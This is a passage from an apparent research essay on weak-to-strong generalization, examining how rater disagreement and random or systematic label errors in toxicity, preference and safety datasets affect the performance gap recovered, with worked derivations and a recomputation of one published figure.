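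Eighteen moderators of online communities on sites such as Reddit and Discord chose the gender, race and politics of 12-person juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's pool of raters. The moderators said they had added people from the groups that the dataset's offensive comments targeted. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications.

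The 14% comes from a model's predictions of how jurors would vote, not from actual votes. The model's average error in predicting an individual juror's rating was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged labels. The baseline was also a different kind of model, so some of the changed decisions may be due to the modelling rather than the choice of jurors.

Still, flipping 14% of a test set's yes-or-no labels can change the results a lot. A fixed model's accuracy can move by up to 14 points in either direction, and the gap between two models by up to 28. The change in the gap depends on how much more often one model matched the flipped labels than the other, as in Derivation 3.

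### Scoring against the spread of ratings

A test can also keep the disagreement and ask a model to predict it. The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks are competitions in which teams train models on the same disputed data. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, report an edition devoted to hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensive language. For each text, a model predicts what share of raters will choose each label. The main score was *cross-entropy*:

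$$-\left[p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\right]$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who chose "toxic" and $q$ is the model's prediction. Lower is better. If 60% of raters chose "toxic", a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.67 and a prediction of 0.99 costs 1.85, even though both are on the majority's side.

The organisers also scored the teams with F1, which compares predicted labels with majority labels. The F1 and cross-entropy rankings were broadly similar, with some large exceptions. On a set of Arabic tweets about women, the two teams that tied for first place by F1 tied for 14th by cross-entropy, with 0.666, only slightly better than the 0.693 that a model would get by answering 50% every time. These two models usually matched the majority label but gave almost no information about how divided the raters were. On low-agreement texts, the 14 best systems predicted the wrong label 46% of the time, which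 is close to guessing.

Cross-entropy cannot reach zero when raters disagree. The best score was 0.185 on conversations with chatbots, where raters were unanimous on 86% of items, and 0.472 on a set of tweets where they were unanimous on 42%. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore warn that scores are not comparable across datasets. The minimum cancels out of PGR, as the noise term in squared error does. A greater danger for PGR is that a few confident mistakes can dominate the score. On the Arabic tweets, a baseline that always predicted the more common label with certainty scored 8.9, while the leading teams scored 0.47.

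The 2025 edition replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, cite earlier work showing that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 5 when a rater chose 6 is penalized less than predicting 1. The datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, but not toxicity.

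Manhattan distance is easier to interpret, but with small panels it can favor a less accurate model. Suppose 10% of potential raters would object to a comment, and four raters are drawn at random. The panel will be unanimous 66% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.10 will miss the panel's share by 0.13 on average, while a model that predicts 0 will miss by only 0.10. Squared error and cross-entropy don't have this flaw, so they are better choices for Civil Comments, where most comments have four raters.

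The 2025 edition also asked teams to predict the answers of named individuals, as *Jury Learning* does. For irony, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the task didn't test whether a model can predict a new rater's answers. Re-scoring against simulated raters may therefore be less reliable than it seems.

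### When a platform needs one rule

One could argue that majority labels are still the right target, because a platform must either keep a comment or remove it. The decision that most people support overrules the fewest people, and scoring the model against any other target would test it on a task it will never perform.

Gordon and colleagues accept much of this in their 2021 study. They use the same argument against scoring models on the spread of ratings, because a model could predict every split perfectly and still anger many users once a platform converts its predictions into decisions. Their method still scores a single decision, and the majority answer still gets the highest accuracy. The adjusted score also reflects how many people even the best decision overrules, which matters when deciding whether to automate moderation at all.

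*Jury Learning* goes further, because the majority label depends on who the annotators are. In one dataset from the 2023 shared task, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Whenever the two groups split completely, the Muslim annotators labelled the tweet as hate speech and the others did not. These votes were tied at three each, so the organisers chose the majority label at random. A platform that trained on these labels would be applying a single rule that had been set at random for those tweets.

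A single rule doesn't require a 50% threshold either. A forum for children might reasonably remove any comment that a fifth of readers find toxic. I think the objection holds when a platform has decided whose ratings count, chosen a threshold and collected enough ratings to apply both. A PGR computed on those labels would give the platform the information it needs. Most toxicity datasets don't meet these conditions.

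### What these studies leave open about PGR

These studies re-score single models, or rank models trained separately on the same kind of labels. None re-scores a weak supervisor, a student trained on its labels and a strong ceiling together, so we can't tell from a large drop in one model's score how recovery would change.

The deconvolution figures allow a rough calculation, with a random scorer as the weak supervisor, the competition network as the student and the oracle as the ceiling:

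| Labels | Random scorer | Network | Oracle | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.5 | 0.973 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Individual, slips removed | 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.734 | 0.97 |

Both classifiers lose about half of their lead over chance, and PGR hardly changes, which resembles the even compression in Derivation 1. This result is weak evidence about real experiments, because a random supervisor creates a gap so wide that small changes in the other scores barely affect PGR. The difference between the network and the oracle shrinks from 0.027 to 0.008, which would be too small a gap for a usable PGR.

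On mislabelled ImageNet images, by contrast, correcting the labels changed the models' scores by very different amounts. But those models had all learned from the dataset's own labels. A weak-to-strong student learns from its supervisor's predictions, so whether it picks up the same errors depends on whether those predictions reproduce them.

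## Controlled experiments: what a student learns from random and from systematic label errors

Errors in training labels can change all three models behind PGR. Their effect is hard to see in an ordinary toxicity dataset because nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. Some experiments avoid this problem by adding known kinds of errors to labels that the researchers treat as correct.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

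Burns and colleagues did this with SciQ, a set of school science questions. They ran each question and candidate answer through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the model's internal features. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these features. A probe that uses every feature can copy any probe that uses only some of them, by giving the others a weight of zero. This let the researchers control exactly which errors a student could reproduce.

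The weak supervisors used only some of the features and trained on 10,000 correctly labelled examples. The students used all the features and trained on yes-or-no labels for another 13,000. There were three versions of those labels:

- **Reproducible errors.** The labels came straight from a weak probe. The students barely improved on their supervisors, and they agreed with the weak labels more often than those labels were right, so they had learned some of the errors.
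- **Random errors.** The researchers took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as inaccurate as the weak probe's. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves.
- **A mixture.** The researchers took the labels of a probe with 300 features and added random flips. The student ended up about as accurate as the 300-feature probe had been before the flips.

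If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, three in four are still right for any kind of question. A student that learns the more common answer will therefore be right nearly every time, and will disagree with about a quarter of its training labels. But if the supervisor gets one kind of question wrong every time, the more common answer for that kind is wrong, and extra examples only make the student more confident in it.

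The mixture of random and systematic errors is the most useful comparison for toxicity data, where labels contain both. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models on several datasets. They again started from correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor would have got wrong. In different versions, they flipped the labels of random texts, the longest texts, the shortest texts, the texts on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or the texts on which it was most confidently correct. Recovery varied widely even though every set of labels was equally accurate. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real supervisor's labels, they often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. Students learned the errors much faster when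 the longest texts had the wrong labels.

The length result is relevant to rater mistakes because tired raters may miss insults more often in long posts. The experiment was more extreme, since it flipped the label of every text above a certain length. A student can still learn the right answer if raters label most long posts correctly, but if they miss most of the insults in long posts, the student can learn to miss them too.

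Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by adding to each question a sentence giving the weak supervisor's answer. The student learned to copy that answer, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

An identity term could work as a weaker cue of the same kind. If a supervisor flags most comments that contain the word "gay", the student can predict those labels from the word alone. No experiment described here tests this directly, and the word would predict only some of the supervisor's labels. Real supervisors' errors are also harder to copy than the added sentence suggests. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students, despite having more capacity to do so. However, that finding covers all the mistakes a small language model makes, and a habit tied to a single word is probably among the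 easiest to learn.

### Which errors pass through the student

Mathematical work on weak-to-strong training mostly agrees with these experiments. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result for tasks scored by squared error:

$$\text{student's true error} \le \text{supervisor's true error} - \text{misfit}$$

The *misfit* is the student's error in predicting the weak labels. If the supervisor's true error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's true error is at most 0.20. A student that reproduces the weak labels perfectly has no misfit, so it does not improve on the supervisor. Random errors produce a large misfit because no student can predict them. The proof of this bound assumes that the student can represent the correct answer and that its possible answers form a convex set, as they do when training adjusts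 only a model's last layer.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, similarly conclude that in classification, students improve on their supervisors when they can't fit the supervisors' mistakes without making further errors. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, show that in a highly simplified model, a student can succeed even when its weak labels are close to random guesses. Under other conditions in the same model, the student does no better than chance.

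Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, separate a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In the simplest case,

$$\text{student's error} = \text{error with correct labels} + \text{representable part of supervisor's error}$$

In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 in one situation and 6 in the other, which is worse than its supervisors' average. Their theory covers simple students, such as a linear classifier on fixed features, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

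They also prove that a researcher can't tell from weak labels alone which situation they are in. Two cases can have identical inputs, weak labels and trained students but different correct answers, so that the student is better than its supervisor in one case and worse in the other. They propose collecting a small number of correct labels to resolve this. On toxicity data, a researcher would first have to decide whose judgement counts as correct.

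### Model-written labels for Civil Comments

The closest experiment on toxicity data is by Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*. They wanted to know how best to combine a few good labels with many worse ones:

1. They trained nine copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 220,000 human-labelled comments from Civil Comments. They stopped after one pass through the data so that the models would still make plenty of errors.
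2. They averaged the nine models' toxicity scores on a separate set of comments. These averages became the labels for 878,620 comments, while another 46,232 kept their human labels.
3. They trained new BERT models on the two kinds of label in different ways, and tested them against human labels.

| How the new model trained | AUC |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 94.2% to 94.3% |
| All labels, treated alike | 94.2% to 94.3% |
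| All labels, each marked as human or model-written | 94.2% to 94.3% |
| All labels, with a separate output for each kind | 94.7% |
| All labels, then human labels only | 94.9% |

Adding 878,620 model-written labels to 46,232 human ones made almost no difference to the new model if training treated both kinds alike. The added labels helped only when training gave the human labels a special role.

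The nine labelling models were too similar to stand in for nine human raters. Nanda and colleagues considered turning each model's score into a yes-or-no vote, like a human rater's, but this made the combined labels much less accurate because the models' answers were highly correlated.

The model-written labels increased identity bias only slightly. Nanda and colleagues measured this bias with Borkan and colleagues' average equality gap. The model trained only on human labels gave harmless comments about an identity group higher toxicity scores than other harmless comments 67.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With model-written labels, the figure rose to at most 68.2%.

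This does not prove that the human labels caused most of the bias. A model can learn to associate a group with toxicity from correct labels, as Dixon and colleagues found for Wikipedia comments. Part of the difference may not be an error. A comment counts as harmless if fewer than half of its raters objected, but one that 40% objected to should still score higher than one that none objected to. If comments about identity attract more partial objections, even a perfect model would give them higher scores on average.

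The small increase suggests that the supervisor and ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment could have similar identity bias, since the bias was nearly as large in a model that learned directly from human labels. A bias that the supervisor, student and ceiling share equally doesn't change PGR when it is measured against the original test labels.

### A small change in label quality

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with better model-written labels. They trained the labelling models on 880,000 comments, which raised the labels' accuracy from 95% to 95.5%. In the first experiment, a final round of training on human labels had raised AUC by 0.6 points over treating all the labels alike. With the better labels, it raised AUC by only 0.1 points.

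A half-point gain in accuracy is larger than it seems, because a model that never flags anything would already score above 90%. The AUC of the model-written labels rose from 96% to 97%, which means about a quarter fewer ranking errors. Nanda and colleagues still call the sensitivity unexpected and warn that their results may not apply to other settings.

Comparisons of weak-to-strong methods could be similarly sensitive. A method that corrects the supervisor's errors may look useful with one supervisor and nearly useless with a slightly better one.

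The study doesn't report PGR, and PGR can't be calculated from its results. The labelling models and the new models all used BERT, so the student had no advantage in size, and no model was trained on human labels for the same comments to provide a ceiling. The "clean" labels were ordinary Civil Comments ratings, which most often come from four people who frequently disagree. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be biased and call them clean only because they are less biased than the model-written ones. The test used the same kind of labels, so the 0.6-point benefit may partly come from learning the raters' habits.

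One of their methods, *loss correction*, shows how hard it is to correct such labels with a simple formula. It assumes that model-written labels are wrong at a fixed rate for each class, whatever the comment says. Nanda and colleagues estimated the rates from comments on which nearly all raters agreed. The labelling models' scores averaged about 5% for comments that no rater found toxic, but only about 60% for comments that at least 90% of raters found toxic. The method therefore treated 40% of toxic labels as wrong, although many of the models may just have been too cautious. A fixed rate also cannot describe errors that are more common in comments about certain groups.

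### When a group's share of the data changes

A student can also learn from comments that differ from those its supervisor trained on. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study what happens when a minority group's share differs between the two training sets. In one of their image datasets, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and the minority appear in front of land. A model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird.

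Their theory is easiest to follow when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weak labels. The models' errors are then proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } k + (t-a)^2 s \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + (b-a)^2 s$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $t$ are the minority's shares of the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test set. The number $k$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of group-related features the supervisor uses. The number $s$ measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's representation.

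If the minority has the same share of both training sets, $b - a$ is zero and the student always beats its supervisor. If the minority instead makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and half of the test set, the supervisor's error is $k + 0.01s$ and the student's is $1 + 0.09s$. With $k = 2$, the student does worse whenever $s$ is above 12.5, however many weak labels it has.

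The reason is similar to what happens when someone fits a line to scattered points. The line becomes less reliable further from the middle of the points. A student trained on a different mix of groups gets more of its labels from the region where its supervisor is less reliable.

Liu and colleagues then tested the pattern on four image datasets, training only the last layer of existing vision models. When the supervisor's data were balanced, the student's gain over the supervisor grew as the student's data became more balanced. When the supervisor's data had the original imbalance, the gain was positive if the student's data had it too, but shrank as the student's data became more balanced.

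None of the datasets contain comments, so applying the result to toxicity is an inference. The most natural equivalent of a waterbird on land is a harmless comment that mentions an identity group, because it breaks the link between the group and abuse. The theory predicts smaller gains if such comments make up different shares of the supervisor's and the student's training data.

Balancing a training set to have equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments can cause this mismatch. Borkan and colleagues found that 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. With those rates, balancing roughly doubles the share of comments that mention homosexuality, but cuts the share of all comments that mention it harmlessly by almost half. This matters only if the experimenter balances one training set and not the other. Burns and colleagues split a single dataset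 into two halves, so the groups' shares should be about equal in both. A mismatch is more likely when the weak labels come from an existing classifier trained on different comments.

In the theory, both models' errors are also proportional to the variance of random noise in the supervisor's training labels. Without this noise, neither model would make errors, even with unbalanced groups. Random rater mistakes can therefore lead a supervisor to make systematic errors, because it has less evidence about rare kinds of comment. The student then learns from those errors.

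### Does label noise hurt the ceiling more than the student?

The ceiling model trains directly on human labels, including their random errors. The student trains on the predictions of a supervisor that has already averaged many human labels, which removes some of the noise. If random errors therefore harmed the ceiling more than the student, noisy human labels would narrow the gap and make PGR look better.

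We can check this idea with the theory of Dong and colleagues, which gives formulas for the error that random label noise causes in each model. Here, as in their simulations, the weak supervisor uses 200 relevant features and the strong model uses 100. The *overlap* measures how many of those features the two models effectively share. The table shows results for a supervisor trained on 5,000 human labels, a student trained on 5,000 weak labels, and a ceiling trained on human labels for all 10,000 examples. It lists each error as a percentage of the noise variance and ignores every other source of error.

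| Overlap | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features | 4.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| 50 features | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 90 features | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

Noise hurts the supervisor most in every row. Whether it hurts the ceiling more than the student depends on the overlap. Dong and colleagues explain why with the example of recognising a car's brand. If the supervisor uses the car's shape and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's mistakes about shapes act like random errors in the student's training, and they average out. If both use the shape, the student can learn the same mistakes.

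The number of labels used to train the ceiling also matters. A ceiling trained on human labels for only 5,000 examples would have an error of about 2.0, slightly higher than the student's even with an overlap of 90. Two experiments could therefore report different PGRs because one used twice as many labels to train its ceiling.

The amount of noise does not appear in the table because it cancels out of PGR when noise is the only source of error. It matters when models also make errors for other reasons, such as lacking the features they need. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on PGR that rises as noise grows relative to those other errors. In their simulations with very little noise, students sometimes failed to beat their supervisors. Averaging out noise is one of a student's main advantages in this theory, and accurate labels leave less noise to average out.

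In this model, noisier human training labels should, if anything, raise PGR, so random training errors are a poor explanation for low recovery on toxicity data. But the theory describes linear models whose label noise is unrelated to the text, and it does not cover errors that raters share.

Burns and colleagues' SciQ experiment provides a separate check on the ceiling, because training a strong model on correct labels with random flips is like training the ceiling model on human labels with random errors. The probes in that experiment were much more accurate than their training labels, so random errors need not lower the ceiling by much when there are thousands of examples. The harm could be greater on toxicity data, where few comments are toxic and many are contested.

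Contested comments could also put the ceiling at a disadvantage because yes-or-no labels don't record how divided the raters were, while the supervisor's probabilities may give the student some of that information. Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on the share of raters, instead of the majority label, raised their best model's AUC by only 0.007. That could still matter if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only a few hundredths. Training the ceiling on the raters' shares would remove the disadvantage.

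### Rewarding confidence on contested comments

Students recover more of the gap if they can resist their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues encouraged this with a *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own current answers. For each example, the student's training target is

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{weak label} + \alpha \times \text{student's own answer}$$

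The student's own answer is its current probability turned into a 0 or a 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

On ordinary language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. The method slightly reduced performance for smaller students. When the question revealed the weak label, PGR averaged only 4.6% and varied widely between tasks.

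None of the 22 language datasets was a toxicity dataset, so the effect on contested comments has to be worked out from the formula. Suppose 40% of raters would call a comment toxic, the supervisor gives it a label of 0.40, and the cut-off for the student's own prediction is 0.50. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the student's target is 0.85 if it predicts 0.52, but 0.10 if it predicts 0.48. A difference of 0.04 in the prediction becomes a difference of 0.75 in the target, and both targets are further from the raters' split than the weak label was.

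Accuracy would hardly reveal this, since it depends only on which side of the cut-off a prediction falls. The student's accuracy could rise if its initial predictions usually match the majority, even as its probabilities become worse estimates of how many people would object. Scoring those probabilities against the share of raters who objected would reveal the decline.

The result also depends on what the student learned in pretraining. If it learned that people often use a dialect phrase harmlessly, the confidence loss can help it reject a supervisor that flags the phrase, but if it learned to associate the phrase with abuse, the same loss will strengthen that association. Burns and colleagues' results favour the first outcome on tasks where the answers are reasonably clear.

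The rarity of toxic comments creates a more practical problem. Burns and colleagues choose the cut-off so that exactly half of each training batch counts as positive, which suits their balanced datasets. If 8% of comments are toxic, a batch of 32 would contain about two or three toxic comments, but the method would push 16 towards "toxic". They note that the cut-off needs to change for unbalanced data, and they report poor results with simpler confidence losses on such data.

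After ordinary weak-to-strong training, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes it less for confidently disagreeing with a weak label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and group shares. On the waterbird images, it raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by an average of 21% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training.

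When only the student's data were balanced, selecting confident examples removed more of the minority group than of the majority. According to the theory, this helped because it made the student's data more like the supervisor's. On toxicity data, the same selection would probably remove contested comments and might also remove many harmless mentions of identity groups. A researcher would need to test the retrained student on those comments separately.

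*Trust Functions* (2026) chooses examples in another way, by training a separate model on labelled data to predict whether each weak label is correct. The student then gets only the labels that seem most trustworthy. For toxicity, "correct" would mean matching the reference label. If raters often marked a harmless dialect phrase as offensive, the filter would learn to accept weak labels that repeat this error.

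## Weak-to-strong experiments on safety data: what the published recovery figures show

Published weak-to-strong experiments on toxicity, harm and preference data have recovered from about a tenth to nearly two thirds of the performance gap. Experiments on questions with factual answers cover a similar range, so recovery on safety data may not be unusually low. Several of the safety experiments did not use human ratings as test labels, which limits how much rater disagreement can explain.

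### Is recovery lower on safety data?

The best-known evidence that recovery is lower on preference data than on language tasks comes from Burns and colleagues. With ordinary fine-tuning, their largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap on language tasks. They also trained reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, on the private comparisons that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. On this data, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

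These results are weak evidence about safety. The language tasks did not include toxicity, and harm is only one of many things that could affect which reply people prefer. Recovery can also be low without disputed labels. Burns and colleagues found it was close to zero on chess puzzles when the supervisor was very small, even though each puzzle has a known best move.

Two other studies tested safety more directly. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) trained small, early GPT models to spot unsafe prompts and, separately, to continue text without becoming toxic. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons.

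For comparison, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) applied the standard procedure to three sets of questions with settled answers: SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about short everyday stories).

The table shows results for ordinary weak-to-strong training, without any method designed to improve it.

| Task | Study | Supervisor and student | Source of test labels | Supervisor, student, ceiling | PGR |
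|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot reply | Burns and colleagues | GPT-4 family, many sizes | Human comparisons | – | about 0.10 |
| Unsafe prompts | Ye and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | Where the prompt came from | 0.725, 0.750, 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of generated text (lower is better) | Ye and colleagues | GPT-1, GPT-2 | Perspective API | 0.259, 0.222, 0.200 | 0.63 |
| Harmless replies | Jeon and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 7 billion parameters | GPT-4o | 59.8%, 61.5%, 67.0% | 0.23 |
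| Amazon reviews | Jeon and colleagues | Same two models | Customers' ratings | 67.7%, 68.6%, 69.4% | 0.53 |
| SciQ | Lang and colleagues (2026) | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | Answer key | 64.7%, 77.9%, 93.4% | 0.46 |
| BoolQ | Lang and colleagues (2026) | Same two models | Answer key | 64.9%, 65.9%, 89.9% | 0.04 |
| CosmosQA | Lang and colleagues (2026) | Same two models | Answer key | 67.2%, 72.0%, 89.7% | 0.21 |

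The lowest figure comes from BoolQ, where the answers are factual. The ceiling model got 90% of those questions right, so the labels were clear enough for a large model to learn. When Lang and his co-authors replaced the GPT-2 supervisor with a better one, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, PGR rose to 0.18 on BoolQ but hardly changed on the other two datasets. The effect of the confidence loss varied even more. On BoolQ, it lowered PGR to −0.11 with the GPT-2 supervisor and raised it to 0.33 with the Qwen supervisor. A recovery figure for one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to how hard a subject is.

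The two Qwen2.5 results are the closest to a matched comparison, and recovery was lower on harmless replies than on reviews. But the gap between supervisor and ceiling on the reviews was only 1.7 percentage points. The measures also differ, since the review models chose a label and the other models wrote replies for GPT-4o to judge. Recovery may be lower on safety data, but these results do not establish it.

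### OpenAI's preference data

Could flawed labels turn a recovery of one half into one tenth? Evenly spread random errors could not, because they leave PGR unchanged.

Rater habits that only the ceiling model had learned are also an unlikely cause of a low PGR. If the true scores were, for example, 0.60 for the supervisor, 0.65 for the student and 0.70 for the ceiling, the PGR would be 0.5. If these habits raised only the ceiling's score, lowering the PGR to 0.1 would require a measured gap of 0.50 between supervisor and ceiling, which would put the ceiling at an impossible 1.10.

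The labels could still produce such a drop if the student lost a bias that the supervisor, the ceiling model and the raters shared, as in the earlier example where PGR fell from 0.6 to 0.2. The published results don't rule this out, and outsiders can't re-rate the comparisons because the dataset is private.

More direct evidence of a learning problem comes from students much larger than their supervisors. Their accuracy on the reward data often rose and then fell before they had seen all the training examples once. The test labels didn't change, so the fall must have come from what the students were learning. Burns and colleagues attribute it to the students picking up their supervisors' errors.

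Before seeing any weak labels, the student also received an extra round of training in which it learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without information about which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same training. Stopping the later training when the student performed best against the reference labels added about another five points on its own. Together, the two changes brought PGR to roughly 30–40%, close to the results on language tasks and chess.

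The recovered share tripled or quadrupled even though neither change altered the preference labels used for testing, or any flaws in them. This suggests that at least half of the difference in recovery between the reward data and the language tasks came from how the student learned.

Choosing the best stopping point required labels that a weak-to-strong student is not supposed to have. Some of the replies also came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned something from their text that its supervisor could not teach it.

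Students also very often gave the same answers as their supervisors on every type of task. This limits recovery under any set of labels, because a student's accuracy can't exceed its supervisor's by more than the share of items they answer differently. If they differ on 4% of comparisons, relabelling the test set can't produce a gain of more than four percentage points.

Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward results as an open question. They did not test whether rater disagreement contributed to it.

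### A toxicity figure that needs correcting

For the text-continuation task, Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373. Their own scores give a different answer:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.222 - 0.259}{0.200 - 0.259} = \frac{-0.037}{-0.059} \approx 0.63$$

Lower toxicity is better, so both differences are negative and the signs cancel. The printed figure is the share of the gap that the student did *not* recover:

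$$\frac{0.222 - 0.200}{0.259 - 0.200} = \frac{0.022}{0.059} \approx 0.373$$

A reversed scale can't explain the discrepancy, because the same table gives the supervisor a PGR of 0 and the ceiling a PGR of 1. The current version of the paper still prints 0.373. The correction turns a mediocre result into the highest recovery in the table above, which matters for any argument that recovery is low on toxicity data.

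I also don't think 0.63 is good evidence that weak-to-strong training worked. The models in this experiment wrote text instead of classifying it. The supervisor, apparently GPT-1, trained on web text that Perspective API had scored below 0.5 for toxicity. The student, apparently GPT-2, then trained on continuations that the supervisor wrote. The ceiling model trained on the original web text. All three models then continued a set of prompts, and Perspective API scored the results.

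A model can get a low toxicity score without writing well. If the student had answered every prompt with the same bland sentence, and Perspective had scored that sentence at 0.05, its PGR would have been 3.5. Some of the real student's text was close to nonsense. In both of the toxicity examples in the paper's appendix, its output drifted into phrases about New York City and a "black knight", regardless of the prompt.

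The experiment also lacks a score for GPT-2 before this training. If GPT-2 already wrote less toxic text than GPT-1, some of the apparent recovery came from GPT-2's pretraining and would have appeared with almost any harmless training text.

### Perspective scores as reference labels

Jigsaw trained Perspective API on people's ratings, so disagreement among those people may have influenced its scores. But no panel of raters judged the continuations in this experiment, and a given version of the service should give the same text the same score every time. The test is therefore not affected by a rater's accidental mistake in scoring a continuation or by which four people happen to be on a panel.

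Perspective's errors are mostly systematic, and whether they change PGR depends on which model's continuations they affect. If Perspective scored every continuation 0.05 too high, all three averages would rise by the same amount and PGR would stay at 0.63. If it scored only the student's continuations too high, by 0.01 on average, the student's true average would be 0.212 and its true PGR about 0.80.

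The appendix gives some reason to worry about uneven errors. For a prompt about virtual-reality sickness, the supervisor's continuation said older users "feel ridiculous" and scored 0.505, just above the cut-off for toxic text. The student's continuation included "i am a black knight in the face of the world" and scored 0.455. For a prompt about corruption in Greece, the ceiling model's continuation called someone a "dictator" and scored only 0.082. Two hand-picked prompts cannot show how Perspective scored the whole test set. But an early version of its classifier tended to score harmless sentences containing "black" too high, so the student's tendency to write about a black knight may have raised its toxicity scores.

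Perspective scores also determined which texts the supervisor and the ceiling model trained on. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of harmless sentences about gay people, for example, the filter will remove some of them from the training data. A model trained on what remains may learn to avoid the subject, and Perspective will then score its writing as less toxic, which would count as an improvement on the test.

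The reference labels also depend on the version of the service. Borkan and colleagues found large differences between two versions on sentences about homosexuality, and Ye and colleagues don't say which version they used. Someone who repeated the experiment with another version could get a different PGR from the same text.

### Safety labels based on where a prompt came from

The safety result in the same study, a PGR of 0.18, looks more like one from a standard weak-to-strong experiment. The models classified prompts as safe or unsafe and were scored on accuracy. The dataset contained 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones, so always answering "unsafe" would score about 0.56 on a test set with the same mix.

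The unsafe prompts came from two existing collections, AdvBench and S-Eval. Those collections had too few safe prompts, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write "safe and useful" ones. A prompt's label therefore depended largely on its source. People did not rate the prompts for the study, so rater disagreement can't directly explain the 0.18.

The labels can still be wrong. The appendix lists a question about building a website that autoplays adult videos as unsafe, which many readers would dispute. With one label per prompt and no votes, nobody can tell how common such cases are. But the labels on disputed prompts from a known collection follow a pattern, whereas a small panel's might be down to chance. A model that learns to recognise the collection's style will learn that pattern.

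Mislabelled prompts could lower PGR if the ceiling model had learned to reproduce the wrong labels much better than the supervisor had. To estimate how many it would take, suppose the true PGR was 0.5 and the student's gain of 0.025 was accurate. The true gap between supervisor and ceiling would then be 0.050 instead of the measured 0.138. If the ceiling reproduced the wrong labels 50 percentage points more often than the supervisor and the student did, 8.8% of the test set would have to be mislabelled to account for the difference. If all of these were harmless prompts marked "unsafe", they would make up about one in six of the prompts with that label. Anyone could check this by reading a few hundred of the prompts marked "unsafe".

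The style of the prompts may also have made the task easier than it looks. Most of the published examples of ChatGPT's safe prompts ask for an explanation of a respectable topic, often beginning with "Discuss" or "Describe". A model can learn to label such prompts safe without learning anything about danger. Both the supervisor and the student could use this shortcut, and copying it from the supervisor would not make the student more accurate than the supervisor.

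Ye and colleagues tried to improve the weak labels by training several supervisors on different random samples of the data and letting them vote. The scores rose but PGR fell:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.181 |
| Several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.023 | 0.132 | 0.174 |

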